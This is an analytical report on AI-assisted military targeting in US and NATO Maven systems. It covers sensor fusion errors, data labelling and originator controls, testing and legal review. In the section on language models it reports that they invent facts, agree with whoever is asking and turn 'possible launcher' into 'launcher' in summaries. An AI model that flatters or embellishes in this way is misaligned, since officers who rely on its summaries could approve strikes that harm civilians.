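More recent official statements say less about accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the models distinguish objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), the agency has accredited two imagery models, one of them from Maven, under formal criteria. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official measures the programme's progress over the year by how quickly the models process images, and says the delay improved by 80%. No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public.

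### Matching reports to one object

To combine a photograph with a radar signal, the software has to decide whether both came from the same vehicle, a step engineers call data association. A common method predicts where the object should be and considers only the reports that fall within a region around that point. Simple programs then pick the nearest report, while more sophisticated ones weight each report by the probability that it came from the object.

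Many vehicles could be the launcher. If the radar signal is accurate to within a kilometre, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about three square kilometres. With five truck-sized vehicles per square kilometre, that circle contains about 16 of them. The satellite also took its photograph an hour after the signal, so the launcher may have driven away and a water tanker may have parked under the trees since then.

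If the software mistakenly matches the signal to the tanker, the signal will look like strong evidence that the tanker is a launcher. An investigator could later check the photograph and the signal separately and find both genuine, because the mistake is only in the link between them. To find the mistake, the investigator would need to know why the software linked them and which other vehicles it checked as possible matches.

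The opposite mistake is to treat one launcher as two. Staff might then destroy it and keep searching for a second one that doesn't exist. When two vehicles stand close together, the more careful method can estimate a position somewhere between them, for instance on a house.

### Double counting between allies

Several reports about one object should increase confidence only if they contain separate information. If the shape in the wood has a 10% chance of being a launcher before any reports arrive, the odds are 1 to 9. An ally then reports a launcher. From past experience, such a report is six times as likely when a launcher is there as when it is not, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or an 80% chance.

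The two reports may instead rest on the same drone video. One ally filmed it and wrote the first report, and another received the video under a separate agreement and described it in its own words. The second report then adds no evidence, and the correct figure is still 40%. If a third ally repeated the account and the software counted all three reports as separate evidence, the result would be 96%, even though nobody had looked at the wood again.

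Often the second report is only partly redundant. The second ally's analyst may notice something the first missed, so the second report adds a little evidence, but far less than a new observation would.

Engineers use the term "data incest" for counting the same information more than once as if it came from independent sources. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, points out that keeping track of shared information is generally cumbersome and may be impossible. Secrecy makes this harder for a coalition, because an intelligence service that removes a source from a report to protect that source also removes the clue that another report used it.

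Automatic links between national systems can make the problem worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes a form of circular reasoning in which two connected machines take turns sending each other their estimates, and each treats what it receives as new evidence. Suppose two allies each know the launcher's position to within 10 metres. If their measurements are independent, combining them reduces the typical error to about 7 metres. After four such messages, the receiving system would calculate an error of 3.5 metres, without any new measurement. An officer who believed that figure might approve a strike that the real uncertainty should have ruled out because a house was close by.

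### Covariance intersection

For estimates of position, engineers have a cautious remedy called covariance intersection. It combines two estimates safely even when nobody knows how much information they share. Call the estimated positions x₁ and x₂, and their variances P₁ and P₂, where a variance is the square of the typical error. The method chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates the combined variance P and position x:

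1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂]

The usual formula for combining independent estimates, 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, where P is the variance, gives both estimates full weight. In covariance intersection, the weights add up to one. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the simplest case, two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The usual formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection with equal weights gives 1, which is no more precise than either estimate alone. That result is right if one estimate is a copy of the other, but too cautious if they are independent.

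Along a single line, the method can never beat the better of the two estimates. It is more useful on a map, where errors differ by direction and each variance becomes a small table of numbers, the covariance matrix. Suppose one ally's sensor is accurate to 10 metres from east to west and 50 metres from north to south, and the other ally's sensor is the reverse. With equal weights, the calculation from east to west is

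1/P = 0.5/100 + 0.5/2,500 = 0.0052

so P is about 192 and the typical error about 14 metres. By symmetry, the error from north to south is the same. The usual formula would claim just under 10 metres. The coalition gives up about 4 metres of claimed precision in each direction, and still gets a far better position than either ally could supply alone.

*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proved that no method gives a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection for combining two estimates when the correlation between their errors is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best method. Allies often know something about what they share, for example that two of them use the same satellite. Methods that use such partial knowledge are still an active research area, according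 to *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024).

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, partners exchange what each new measurement adds instead of their finished estimates, because the additions are closer to independent. It also advises comparing the errors a system reports with the errors it actually makes, since a lasting mismatch can reveal an overlooked connection. Exchanging what each measurement adds would require allies to share data closer to the raw measurements, which some will be reluctant to do.

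None of this shows whether the object is a launcher. If both allies have mistaken a water tanker for one, covariance intersection can still produce a sound estimate of the tanker's position. To avoid counting the same evidence of identity twice, staff need to know which observation each report is based on. CSIS describes how Maven displays data from many sources on one map, but not the rule it uses to combine overlapping reports.

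### The shared data model

Software of this kind stores information in a shared data model, or ontology, which defines the types of thing the system can represent, such as vehicles, units, buildings and reports, along with their properties and the links between them. A launcher, for example, gets one entry, which is linked to the photograph, the radar signal and the nearest friendly unit. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) credits this kind of structure with making the AI-enabled workflows in NATO's version possible.

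Somebody has to translate each country's data into the shared model. One ally's database might distinguish confirmed, probable and possible launchers. If the shared model has a single category for all of them, the translation removes the record of how certain each identification was. Even a field called "target" can cause confusion, because the American and NATO definitions differ.

Some entries never pass through a detection model. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), US forces in Iran used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones came from lists that analysts had compiled over decades. Such entries can go out of date, as happened with the school in Minab. On a map, a symbol based on a ten-year-old assessment can look just like one based on this morning's photograph, unless the system stores and displays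 the date of the last check.

A shared model makes mistakes easier to correct. If an analyst changes "launcher" to "water tanker", everyone who uses that instance can see the change. But the original mistake spreads just as easily, and officers from five countries who see the same launcher on their screens may take their agreement as confirmation. The correction may also fail to reach an ally that has already copied the entry into its own system.

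### Ranking and language models

Once the entries exist, staff must decide which to deal with first. Klare reports that US commanders could use Maven to list particular kinds of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

A ranking can hide uncertainty. Suppose staff score each object by multiplying its importance by the chance that the identification is right. A suspected command post with an importance of 10 and a 31% chance of being real scores 3.1. A supply truck with an importance of 3 and a 95% chance scores 2.85, so the command post comes first. That order is sensible for deciding where to send a surveillance drone, but it is dangerous for deciding what to bomb, because the suspected command post probably isn't one. A false report that a target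 survived a strike could also put the same place back on the list.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, process much of the text. Anthropic's Claude did this work in the American system when the war with Iran began. Albergotti reports that it scanned and summarised documents. According to Manson, language models speed up the surrounding work but do not find targets in the images. CSIS reports that Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In principle, a model could identify that a particular truck returns to the same barn every night.

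GZERO Media (2026) reports that the American system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The higher rate would average one target about every 17 seconds over 24 hours. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official who also spoke of a fivefold increase in speed. Both figures come from Manson's reporting, so the CSIS figure should add little support to GZERO Media's.

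Manson lists several weaknesses of such models, including a tendency to invent facts and to agree with whoever is asking. An officer who asks why the vehicle in the wood is a threat may get a persuasive answer even if the vehicle is a tanker. Asking what the vehicle might be would be safer. A summary can also contain less obvious errors, such as changing "possible launcher" to "launcher" or presenting two allies' reports as independent confirmation of the sighting when both relied on the same video. Staff can catch such mistakes by opening the original reports, but they use the summary to avoid reading them all.

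### Nomination and weapon pairing

A target nomination should give commanders the object's identity and location, the evidence for both, and the reason for attacking it. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps began passing Ukraine less complete information, which it called "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". According to Kraus, these often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The corps shared 267 points of interest on its busiest day.

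With only those details, a recipient would know where to look but not why the Americans thought the object was worth attacking. It could send a drone to check if it had one nearby and enough time. Otherwise, the country that fired the weapon and would have to answer for the strike would have the least evidence for it.

The software can also suggest who should fire. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In more recent public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.

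These criteria favour speed. The nearest aircraft may carry a bomb that would also hit the villagers on the road, while another aircraft ten minutes further away carries a smaller bomb. If the comparison leaves out likely civilian harm, an officer has to notice the difference.

Colonel David says NATO's task force is working to connect sensors and weapons from many countries in a single chain. For that to work, the software also needs to account for each government's national caveats. Otherwise it could recommend an aircraft that a red card holder would refuse to send, and the launcher could leave while staff looked for another aircraft.

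## How allies label and restrict the data they share

Suppose the satellite that photographed the wood belongs to one ally. Its government will share the photograph only within NATO, and does not allow it to be used as the basis for an air strike. Once the photograph is in a shared system with thousands of users, those limits will hold only if the other allies respect them or the software applies them.

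### Originator control

Under originator control, a recipient may pass on or reuse shared intelligence only with the consent of the state that supplied it. NATO has long relaxed this rule for circulation within the alliance. Under its security procedures (NATO, 1972), members' classified information could go to anyone in NATO who needed it without the supplier's approval each time, but it remained the supplier's property.

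The supplier of the data also controls its marking. Under the UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), an official who thinks a document carries the wrong marking must consult the originator. Only a government or an international organisation can be an originator, even if a contractor wrote the document. By that rule, a company whose software generates a report for NATO does not gain control over the report.

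A releasability marking names the countries or organisations that may receive a document. If another NATO member's document has only a national marking, American staff may not put it into NATO's system until the originator agrees in writing, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*. The United States also has a stricter marking, ORCON, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) spells out as "Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator". The word "extraction" extends the rule to someone who copies a single fact from a report without passing on the report itself.

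### Limits on purpose

Germany tried to control who received its reconnaissance images and what its partners did with them. In 2017, when its Tornado jets were flying reconnaissance for the US-led coalition against Islamic State (Daesh), a German officer labelled the images before they entered the coalition's shared data space. According to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, which the Bundestag published, the label listed the permitted recipients and ended "For Counter DAESH Operation only".

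Critics feared that Turkey, a coalition member, would use the images Germany shared against Kurdish forces. *Inside the Combined Air and Space Operations Center* describes a similar worry about Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which also had access and supported militias in Syria. German officers vetted missions and images before release, and Germany turned down a Turkish request to share intelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *Germany rejects Turkish request to share intelligence in campaign against Daesh* (2017). Once the images were in the shared space, however, the German military relied on its partners to use them only for the stated purpose.

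A government that does not trust an ally to use its intelligence as agreed can stop sharing it. For years, Britain had given the US Coast Guard intelligence to help it find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that crews could board them and make arrests. In September 2025, the US military began destroying such boats. Britain then suspended the sharing because it feared that the Americans would use its intelligence to select targets, according to unnamed sources cited in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). The same sources said that Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes. Canada's condition works only if American staff can still tell which information came from Canada after they have combined it with their own.

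### The case for enforced labels

Officials at NATO's Task Force Maven think software can protect shared data better than trust can. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that the system can enforce a nation's restrictions, whereas older practice relied on staff not to forward an email. Lubecke also criticised "walled garden" databases, which protect their contents only at the outer boundary, so anyone who gets past it can reach everything inside.

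Coalition networks in Afghanistan worked largely on that principle. Countries arrived with separate national systems and struggled to exchange information, so they connected those systems to a common secret network. Federated Mission Networking, the set of NATO standards that France's Arcadia follows, grew out of that experience. Lubecke said the effort had gone on for a decade and made "incremental, really hard progress".

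Data-centric security, the newer approach, attaches access rules to each item of data. NATO's data strategy, approved by the North Atlantic Council in February 2025, calls for protecting shared data at source under "originator-defined rules". This work now overlaps with Federated Mission Networking, because a NATO list of standards includes both labelling agreements in Spiral 5, one of the network's successive editions.

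### STANAG 4774 and the contents of a label

STANAG 4774, a NATO standardisation agreement, sets the format of a confidentiality label, a small block of machine-readable text that accompanies a file or message. The format follows a model from the US National Security Agency, according to Isode (2026), a supplier of military messaging software. Each label identifies the security policy that applies, gives a classification such as Secret, and can include categories that the policy defines.

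Categories work in different ways. A user must hold every permission in a restrictive category, but needs to match only one entry in a permissive category, such as a list of countries. Informative categories do not affect access. The photograph of the wood might carry this label:

| Part of the label | Value | Test for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | NATO | The system must know this policy's rules |
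| **Classification** | Secret | Clearance of Secret or higher |
| **Restrictive category** | Satellite imagery | Must hold this permission |
| **Permissive category** | Poland, Germany, Netherlands | Must belong to one of these |
| **Informative category** | Handling note | None |

In attribute-based access control, software compares the label with stored information about the user. A Polish analyst with a Secret clearance and the imagery permission can open the photograph. A German officer without the imagery permission can't, and neither can a Belgian general with the highest clearance.

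All these tests concern the person, so the Polish analyst passes them whether the task is planning a supply route or nominating a target. To restrict what the photograph is used for, NATO has to define a category for purpose, which the standard allows, and the software has to identify the user's task. Every other system that receives the photograph must also support the new category.

### STANAG 4778 and the link to the data

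STANAG 4778 standardises how systems bind labels to data, because a label is useless if it ends up on the wrong photograph. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers mechanisms "of various types and strengths", so two systems can both follow the standard and offer very different protection. A simple method writes the label into the file's properties, where anyone with the right program can edit it.

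A stronger method uses cryptography. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, then signs the hash and the label together with a secret key. The recipient's system calculates the hash again and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered one pixel or changed "Secret" to "Unclassified". INFODAS, which sells a labelling service of this kind, says the smallest change invalidates the label and blocks the file's release from a classified network.

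This protection creates extra work because even honest editing breaks the link. If an analyst crops the photograph to show only the trees, the cropped version is a new file and needs its own label. The signature on the original does not determine what that label should contain.

According to Rozouvan, Colonel David wrote in June 2026 that NATO's Maven complies with both agreements. The rest of NATO is further behind. NATO had published the standards in 2017, but it was only that same month that NCIA's *Data Centric Security Milestone 1* (2026) announced a tender for a basic tool to label emails and Microsoft Office documents on the alliance's operational network. A staff officer could therefore be attaching unlabelled documents in a system that reads labels.

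### An image that is "not for targeting"

Lubecke explained enforcement to SIGNAL Media with the example of a commercial satellite image that a nation supplies and marks "not for targeting". NATO staff add a corresponding tag to the image's metadata, and the software then keeps the image out of the targeting workflows. Lubecke said this makes it impossible to use the image for targeting by mistake.

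The claim is reasonable for that image in that system, because a tired officer who might overlook a line of text can't select an image that never appears. But the supplying government still depends on NATO's staff to translate its wishes into rules. If they tag the wrong image or forget to connect a new application to the rule, the software will enforce their mistake as reliably as it would a correct instruction.

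The filter could also hide a reason not to strike. Suppose the restricted image shows children in the yard of a building that another sensor has flagged as a command post. If the software removes the image from every targeting screen, the officer who estimates civilian harm won't see the children. A better rule would let staff use the image to stop an attack but not to justify one. The software would then need separate permissions for nominating a target and for checking a nomination.

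*Markings*, a section of the manual for Palantir's general data platform, Foundry, describes "scoped sessions", in which users choose at login which restricted data they will work with. An administrator could create one session for targeting and another for planning to help keep the two tasks separate. According to the manual, some users may have an option to bypass the restriction. NATO's settings may differ from those in the manual.

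### Restrictions on derived products

Most people in a headquarters work at least partly with maps, lists and summaries that people or programs have made from original images, so a restriction that covers only the original images protects little.

When a program in Foundry produces a new dataset from a marked one, the new dataset automatically inherits the marking unless someone explicitly removes it. Users must satisfy every marking on a dataset to see its data, even if they own the dataset.

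Under strict inheritance, each ally's contribution can reduce the number of countries allowed to see the result. If two reports may each go to 20 of NATO's 32 members, as few as eight members could be allowed to receive both. Adding a third such report could leave none. The pilot's country could therefore lose access to the target entry as more allies contribute to it.

Staff therefore need a way to lift restrictions. Palantir's *Remove inherited Markings and Organizations* explains that a programmer adds an instruction to the code that makes the derived dataset, and someone with authority over the marking approves it. Lifting the restriction is sensible if, for example, the code deletes the sensitive coordinates. By default, any later change to the code needs a new approval, but an administrator can switch that requirement off. A programmer could then change the code to leave the coordinates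 in, and nobody would have to review the restriction again.

A second kind of restriction in Foundry limits data to named organisations. In the manual's example, users from organisation A or B can see some data, and a programmer wants to open a derived version to organisation C. The programmer can ask A's administrator alone, and if that administrator agrees, B's restriction is removed too. If NATO set up its members as organisations, one ally could release a product that contained another's intelligence. The programmer can prevent this by listing both organisations, which makes both approvals necessary.

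### The traced outline

All of this depends on the software recording the source of each new item. Suppose an analyst opens the "not for targeting" image for a planning task, which the rules allow, and traces the outline of a building onto a map. If the drawing tool records the image as the source, the outline can inherit the tag. But if the analyst looks at the image on one screen and draws on another, the system records only a new shape by a trusted user. A colleague can then use the shape in a target nomination, even though it was copied from the restricted image.

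An outline traced from a restricted image may cause harm, depending on why the supplier restricted the image. If the image company's licence forbids military targeting, the outline may breach a contract. If the image places buildings 15 metres from their true position, the outline repeats the error, and a bomb could hit the house next door. A tag that only marks the image as restricted does not distinguish these cases. Recording the reason next to the restriction would help, as would making the tool reject any outline without a stated source. An analyst could still enter a false source, but an investigator would then know whom to ask.

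### The language-model summary

An officer might instead ask a language model to summarise ten reports about a village, one of them based on the restricted image. The cautious solution is to give the summary the restrictions of all ten reports. This is easy to automate, but it would bar the whole summary from use in targeting because of perhaps one sentence.

Some labelling products can mark individual paragraphs, tables and images, according to Fortra, which sells one. Labelling a summary this way requires knowing which report each sentence came from. The model that writes the summary could cite the reports, but it might cite the wrong ones, and a sentence that combines two reports has more than one source.

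Filtering the reports before the model reads them is safer. When the officer is working on a target, the software gives the model only the nine permitted reports. This fails if a colleague produces the summary during a planning task and pastes it into the target nomination. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that language models working across large collections of data could compromise nations' control unless NATO builds in safeguards.

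### Systems that drop the label

Labels can also disappear when data moves. An ally might export the image to an older national system that converts it to another format and discards the metadata. Taking a screenshot also loses the metadata. Fortra warns that labels can get lost between systems and that people apply them inconsistently by hand. Fortra has a commercial interest in the problem, but NATO's own tender shows that the alliance still has files to label.

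A cryptographic signature can be used to detect a changed label, but it doesn't help when someone takes a screenshot of labelled data, because the screenshot is a new file with no signature. The receiving system could refuse all unlabelled data, which is the safest rule for the ally supplying the data, but during a battle this could also block an urgent warning from a unit with old equipment. A compromise would be to accept the warning but not use it for targeting until a person has found its source.

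The officials are right that enforced labels work better than trust, as long as the data stays in a system that enforces them. If the German images had been in such a system, it might have stopped a Turkish officer from opening them while planning an operation against Kurdish forces. Once the officer had exported them to a Turkish national system, the only restriction would have been the rule that Germany relied on in 2017.

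### Correct labels on wrong information

On 19 March 2017, German Tornados photographed a group of buildings in the Syrian town of al-Mansoura. The coalition reportedly used the images, among other information, to bomb the site the next day, according to a paper by the Bundestag's research service (2017). Displaced families were sheltering in the main building, a former school that Islamic State had apparently used as a depot.

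The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights counted at least 32 dead, according to *Reports: Germany involved in deadly Syria airstrike* (Winter, 2017). Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, collected local claims ranging from 183 to 420. In July 2017 the coalition said it had found insufficient evidence that the strike killed civilians.

If the reports about the images are correct, the coalition used them for a purpose Germany allowed. The strike was part of a counter-Daesh operation, so software that enforced Germany's restriction perfectly would have permitted their use. The restriction covered only who could use the images and for what purpose, so enforcing it would not have prevented the mistake about who was in the building.

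A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a file since someone signed it, but not that its contents are accurate. An analyst's mistaken report of a launcher will still pass the check. A label's creation date can also mislead, because an officer may attach a new label to an old photograph. NATO's data strategy has separate principles for keeping data secure and for letting users assess its integrity.

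Tight restrictions can make a mistake harder to find. An ally with a source in al-Mansoura might have known that families had moved into the school, but if the label on the target entry excluded that ally, its officers would have had no reason to mention the families.

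## How systems are tested and approved before use

Armed forces can check a new system in four main ways, and passing one check is weak evidence that the system would pass the others. NATO's version of Maven is publicly known to have passed two.

| Check | Question it answers | Public result for NATO's Maven |
|---|---|---|
| **Security accreditation** | Does the system protect classified information? | Passed |
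| **Technical acceptance** | Does it meet the buyer's written requirements? | Passed, but the requirements are not public |
| **Performance testing** | How often is it right, and in what conditions? | Used in exercises, with no published error rates |
| **Legal review** | Could its use break international law? | No published review |

Software could pass security accreditation and technical acceptance because it keeps satellite photographs safe from hackers and displays them as quickly as the contract requires, yet still label a water tanker as a launcher. Performance testing should reveal that weakness. Legal review is also necessary because relying on even an accurate tool can be unlawful in some places. For example, a model that recognised rifles perfectly would be a poor guide to who is a fighter in a region where farmers carry them.

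Technical acceptance can include accuracy if the buyer sets a target for it. NATO has not published its requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set one. Sources also use different names for the milestone that Maven reached in June 2026. SHAPE calls it "full technical operational capability", the defence publisher Janes called it "full operational capability", and Forces News wrote that Maven had achieved "initial operating capability" this year. Militaries normally say "initial" when the first units can use a system and "full" when all the intended units can.

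### What NATO's exercises tested

SHAPE says staff tested Maven extensively over the previous year, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence. The 2026 edition lasted nine days and involved about 8,000 people, according to the Joint Warfare Centre, the NATO body in Norway that designed the exercise. Nearly 550 staff used Maven at the centre, and all of ACO's headquarters used it to follow events and make decisions.

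The centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, said the capabilities they tested "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". This means Maven helped the organisers write the events of the exercise and play the enemy. That is a good test of whether the software can handle hundreds of users, but it does not measure how well a model recognises a launcher under trees.

An exercise could measure some of this, because the organisers of a simulated war know where every simulated launcher is and can count how many target nominations were correct. The count would show how well staff and software handle reports together. It would be a weaker test of image recognition, because a simulator's reports are easier to read than a photograph of a real wood in bad light.

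NATO has a good reason to keep detailed results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which vehicles the software misses. But it could publish who ran the tests and in what kinds of terrain, and show the error rates to members' parliaments in confidence.

### The Principles of Responsible Use

In its first AI strategy, in 2021, NATO and its members committed themselves to six principles for military AI:

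- **Lawfulness:** They will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People will use appropriate judgement and care, and "clear human responsibility shall apply".
- **Explainability and traceability:** AI will be appropriately understandable, and reviewers will be able to examine its sources and procedures.
- **Reliability:** Each application will have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing for those uses will continue throughout its life.
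- **Governability:** Users will be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off if it misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation:** Developers and users will take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

The principles apply to every type of AI application, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Reliability may be the hardest for Maven to meet, because the platform gained about one new application a week in 2025 and each needs its own defined use and tests. In its 2021 strategy, NATO also promised an appropriate risk or impact assessment before deploying any AI, but no such assessment of Maven appears to be public.

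NATO's language has since become looser. The 2021 strategy requires AI applications to be "in accordance with" the principles. NATO's January 2026 digital strategy says the alliance will promote and accelerate the wide use of AI "with consideration for" the principles. A project team can consider a principle and then decide against it. But the newer text does not cancel the older commitment, and NATO repeated the stronger wording when it revised the AI strategy in 2024.

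### The review board's power over a purchase

NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

Under its founding text, published by NATO, the board writes guidance and a certification standard but has no stated power to block a purchase. The people in charge of NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. NATO bodies must follow the certification standard once the board issues it, but national governments can choose whether to use any of the board's work. The text also includes a warning to the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

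Under these rules, the board could not have vetoed the Maven contract. It could have influenced the purchase through the certification standard if the standard had been ready. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) announced that the board would finish it by the end of 2023. In July 2024 NATO was still planning to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certifying AI.

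The standard is also a process standard, so it covers how a team develops and manages a system. A team could document its data, train its users and record its risks, and still produce a model that fails in snow.

Self-assessment is a weak check on a project whose leaders want it to succeed. But giving 32 national nominees a veto could have stretched NATO's six-month purchase to several years, while staff kept using older tools that also make mistakes. A compromise would be to let the board require an independent test before anyone uses an application for targeting, but not stop the contract.

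The 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy aims for more independent testing. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), it made generative AI a top priority. NATO also called for an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using centres linked to its innovation agency, DIANA. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* reports 182 such centres, though many of them test other technologies. Together with DIANA's start-up sites, they span 28 countries. The same page describes a plan to bring new products into members' armed forces within 24 months. It encourages governments to accept risk and promises NATO "standards of approval" to build trust in new products.

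### Whether weapons reviews cover software that recommends

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define these terms, so lawyers disagree about whether they include software that only makes recommendations.

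Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that analytics systems can be means of warfare and so need legal review. On a common definition, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. In Buchan's view, this covers Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings to attack, even though people make the final decision. It does not cover software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. By this test, Maven's detection of launchers would need a review, but an application for planning fuel deliveries would not.

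The ICRC (2022) published a blog post making a similar argument and noting that debates about autonomous weapons often overlook decision aids. Reviewing these aids early also has a practical benefit, because lawyers who examine a model before its purchase have time to ask what data the developers trained it on. They can then attach conditions, such as using it only in terrain where it has done well in tests.

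American practice supports a narrower reading. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare in general. A US Army regulation that Buchan cites limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage, which a screen displaying a proposed target does not do. The Netherlands and Switzerland would include a targeting sensor that forms a critical part of a missile system, but Maven serves many weapons and is not built into any one.

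A broad reading of the weapons review requirement in Additional Protocol I could overwhelm the reviewers. Maps, radios and spreadsheets all influence targeting, and lawyers who had to examine every one would have less time to review weapons such as missiles. The protocol already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and these advisers can assess a particular attack based on the facts available at the time.

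Limiting review to software that identifies, ranks or proposes targets easily answers the objection about maps and radios. The argument about legal advisers is weaker for AI than for older tools. An adviser with a few minutes to examine a nomination can question the photograph, but cannot discover that the model behind it was trained on almost no images of snow. Buchan's reading is therefore more convincing for software that proposes targets, though governments have not settled the matter.

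A review does not guarantee that a model is safe. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a model succeeds in tests, so a good record of telling civilians from combatants may be partly due to luck. An enemy could also change the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

### States outside the treaty, and NATO itself

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and rejects the view that Article 36 is customary law, which would bind it even though it has not joined the Protocol. The ICRC also bases the duty to review weapons on the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined and which require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees that the Conventions require a review before a weapon enters service, but considers this duty narrower than the one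 in Article 36.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, which requires them to review new weapons, but a 2019 article that Buchan cites found that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so. States usually keep the reviews secret, so an ally may not know whether one took place.

Article 36 binds states, and NATO is not a party to the protocol. Any duty to review NATO's Maven software therefore falls on its members. A member whose officers use the software to choose targets has arguably "adopted" it, even though NATO bought it. But each government could assume that NATO had checked the software, while NATO could reply that weapons reviews are a national responsibility.

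### When an update needs a new review

Buchan argues that a material change makes a system "new" again, so it needs another review. Software that defends a country's own networks would need one if developers modified it to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not.

Other rules are stricter. Guidance from the British defence ministry in 2016, which Buchan quotes, requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses the review of cyber weapons as a guide to when AI that keeps learning needs a new review.

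The difference matters for a platform that changes every week. Retraining a detection model may change which vehicles it flags without changing the interface. Under Buchan's test, lawyers would have to decide whether that change was material, and they could do so only if someone had measured it.

### British and American rules

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers systems from planning to disposal and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for applying the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Investigators can question these officers, but the officers work for the ministry that wants the software, so JSP 936 does not provide an outside check.

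Current American policy puts more weight on speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War that listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove. It calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not always behave as its users intend.

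Hegseth's list of blockers does not include legal reviews. But the United States conducts these reviews as a matter of policy, so the strategy does not clearly protect them from a waiver.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems be updated within 90 days, though the directive may not cover software that only makes recommendations. According to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

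The Pentagon has fewer people to do this testing than it had two years ago. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office that oversees operational tests to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Operational testing shows whether a system is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, says Hegseth also barred the office from hiring the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

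A year later, the congressional audit agency GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The law still requires the office to oversee tests of major programmes, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that duty. Whether this requirement covers Maven depends on its cost and on whether officials designate it as a major programme.

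British and American rules therefore differ more in what happens when testing delays a system than in whether they call for testing. A European ally that buys or uses American software cannot assume the software went through the checks the ally's own rules require. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says European governments had made that assumption about American AI-enabled weapons before US policy changed.

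### The Political Declaration and REAIM

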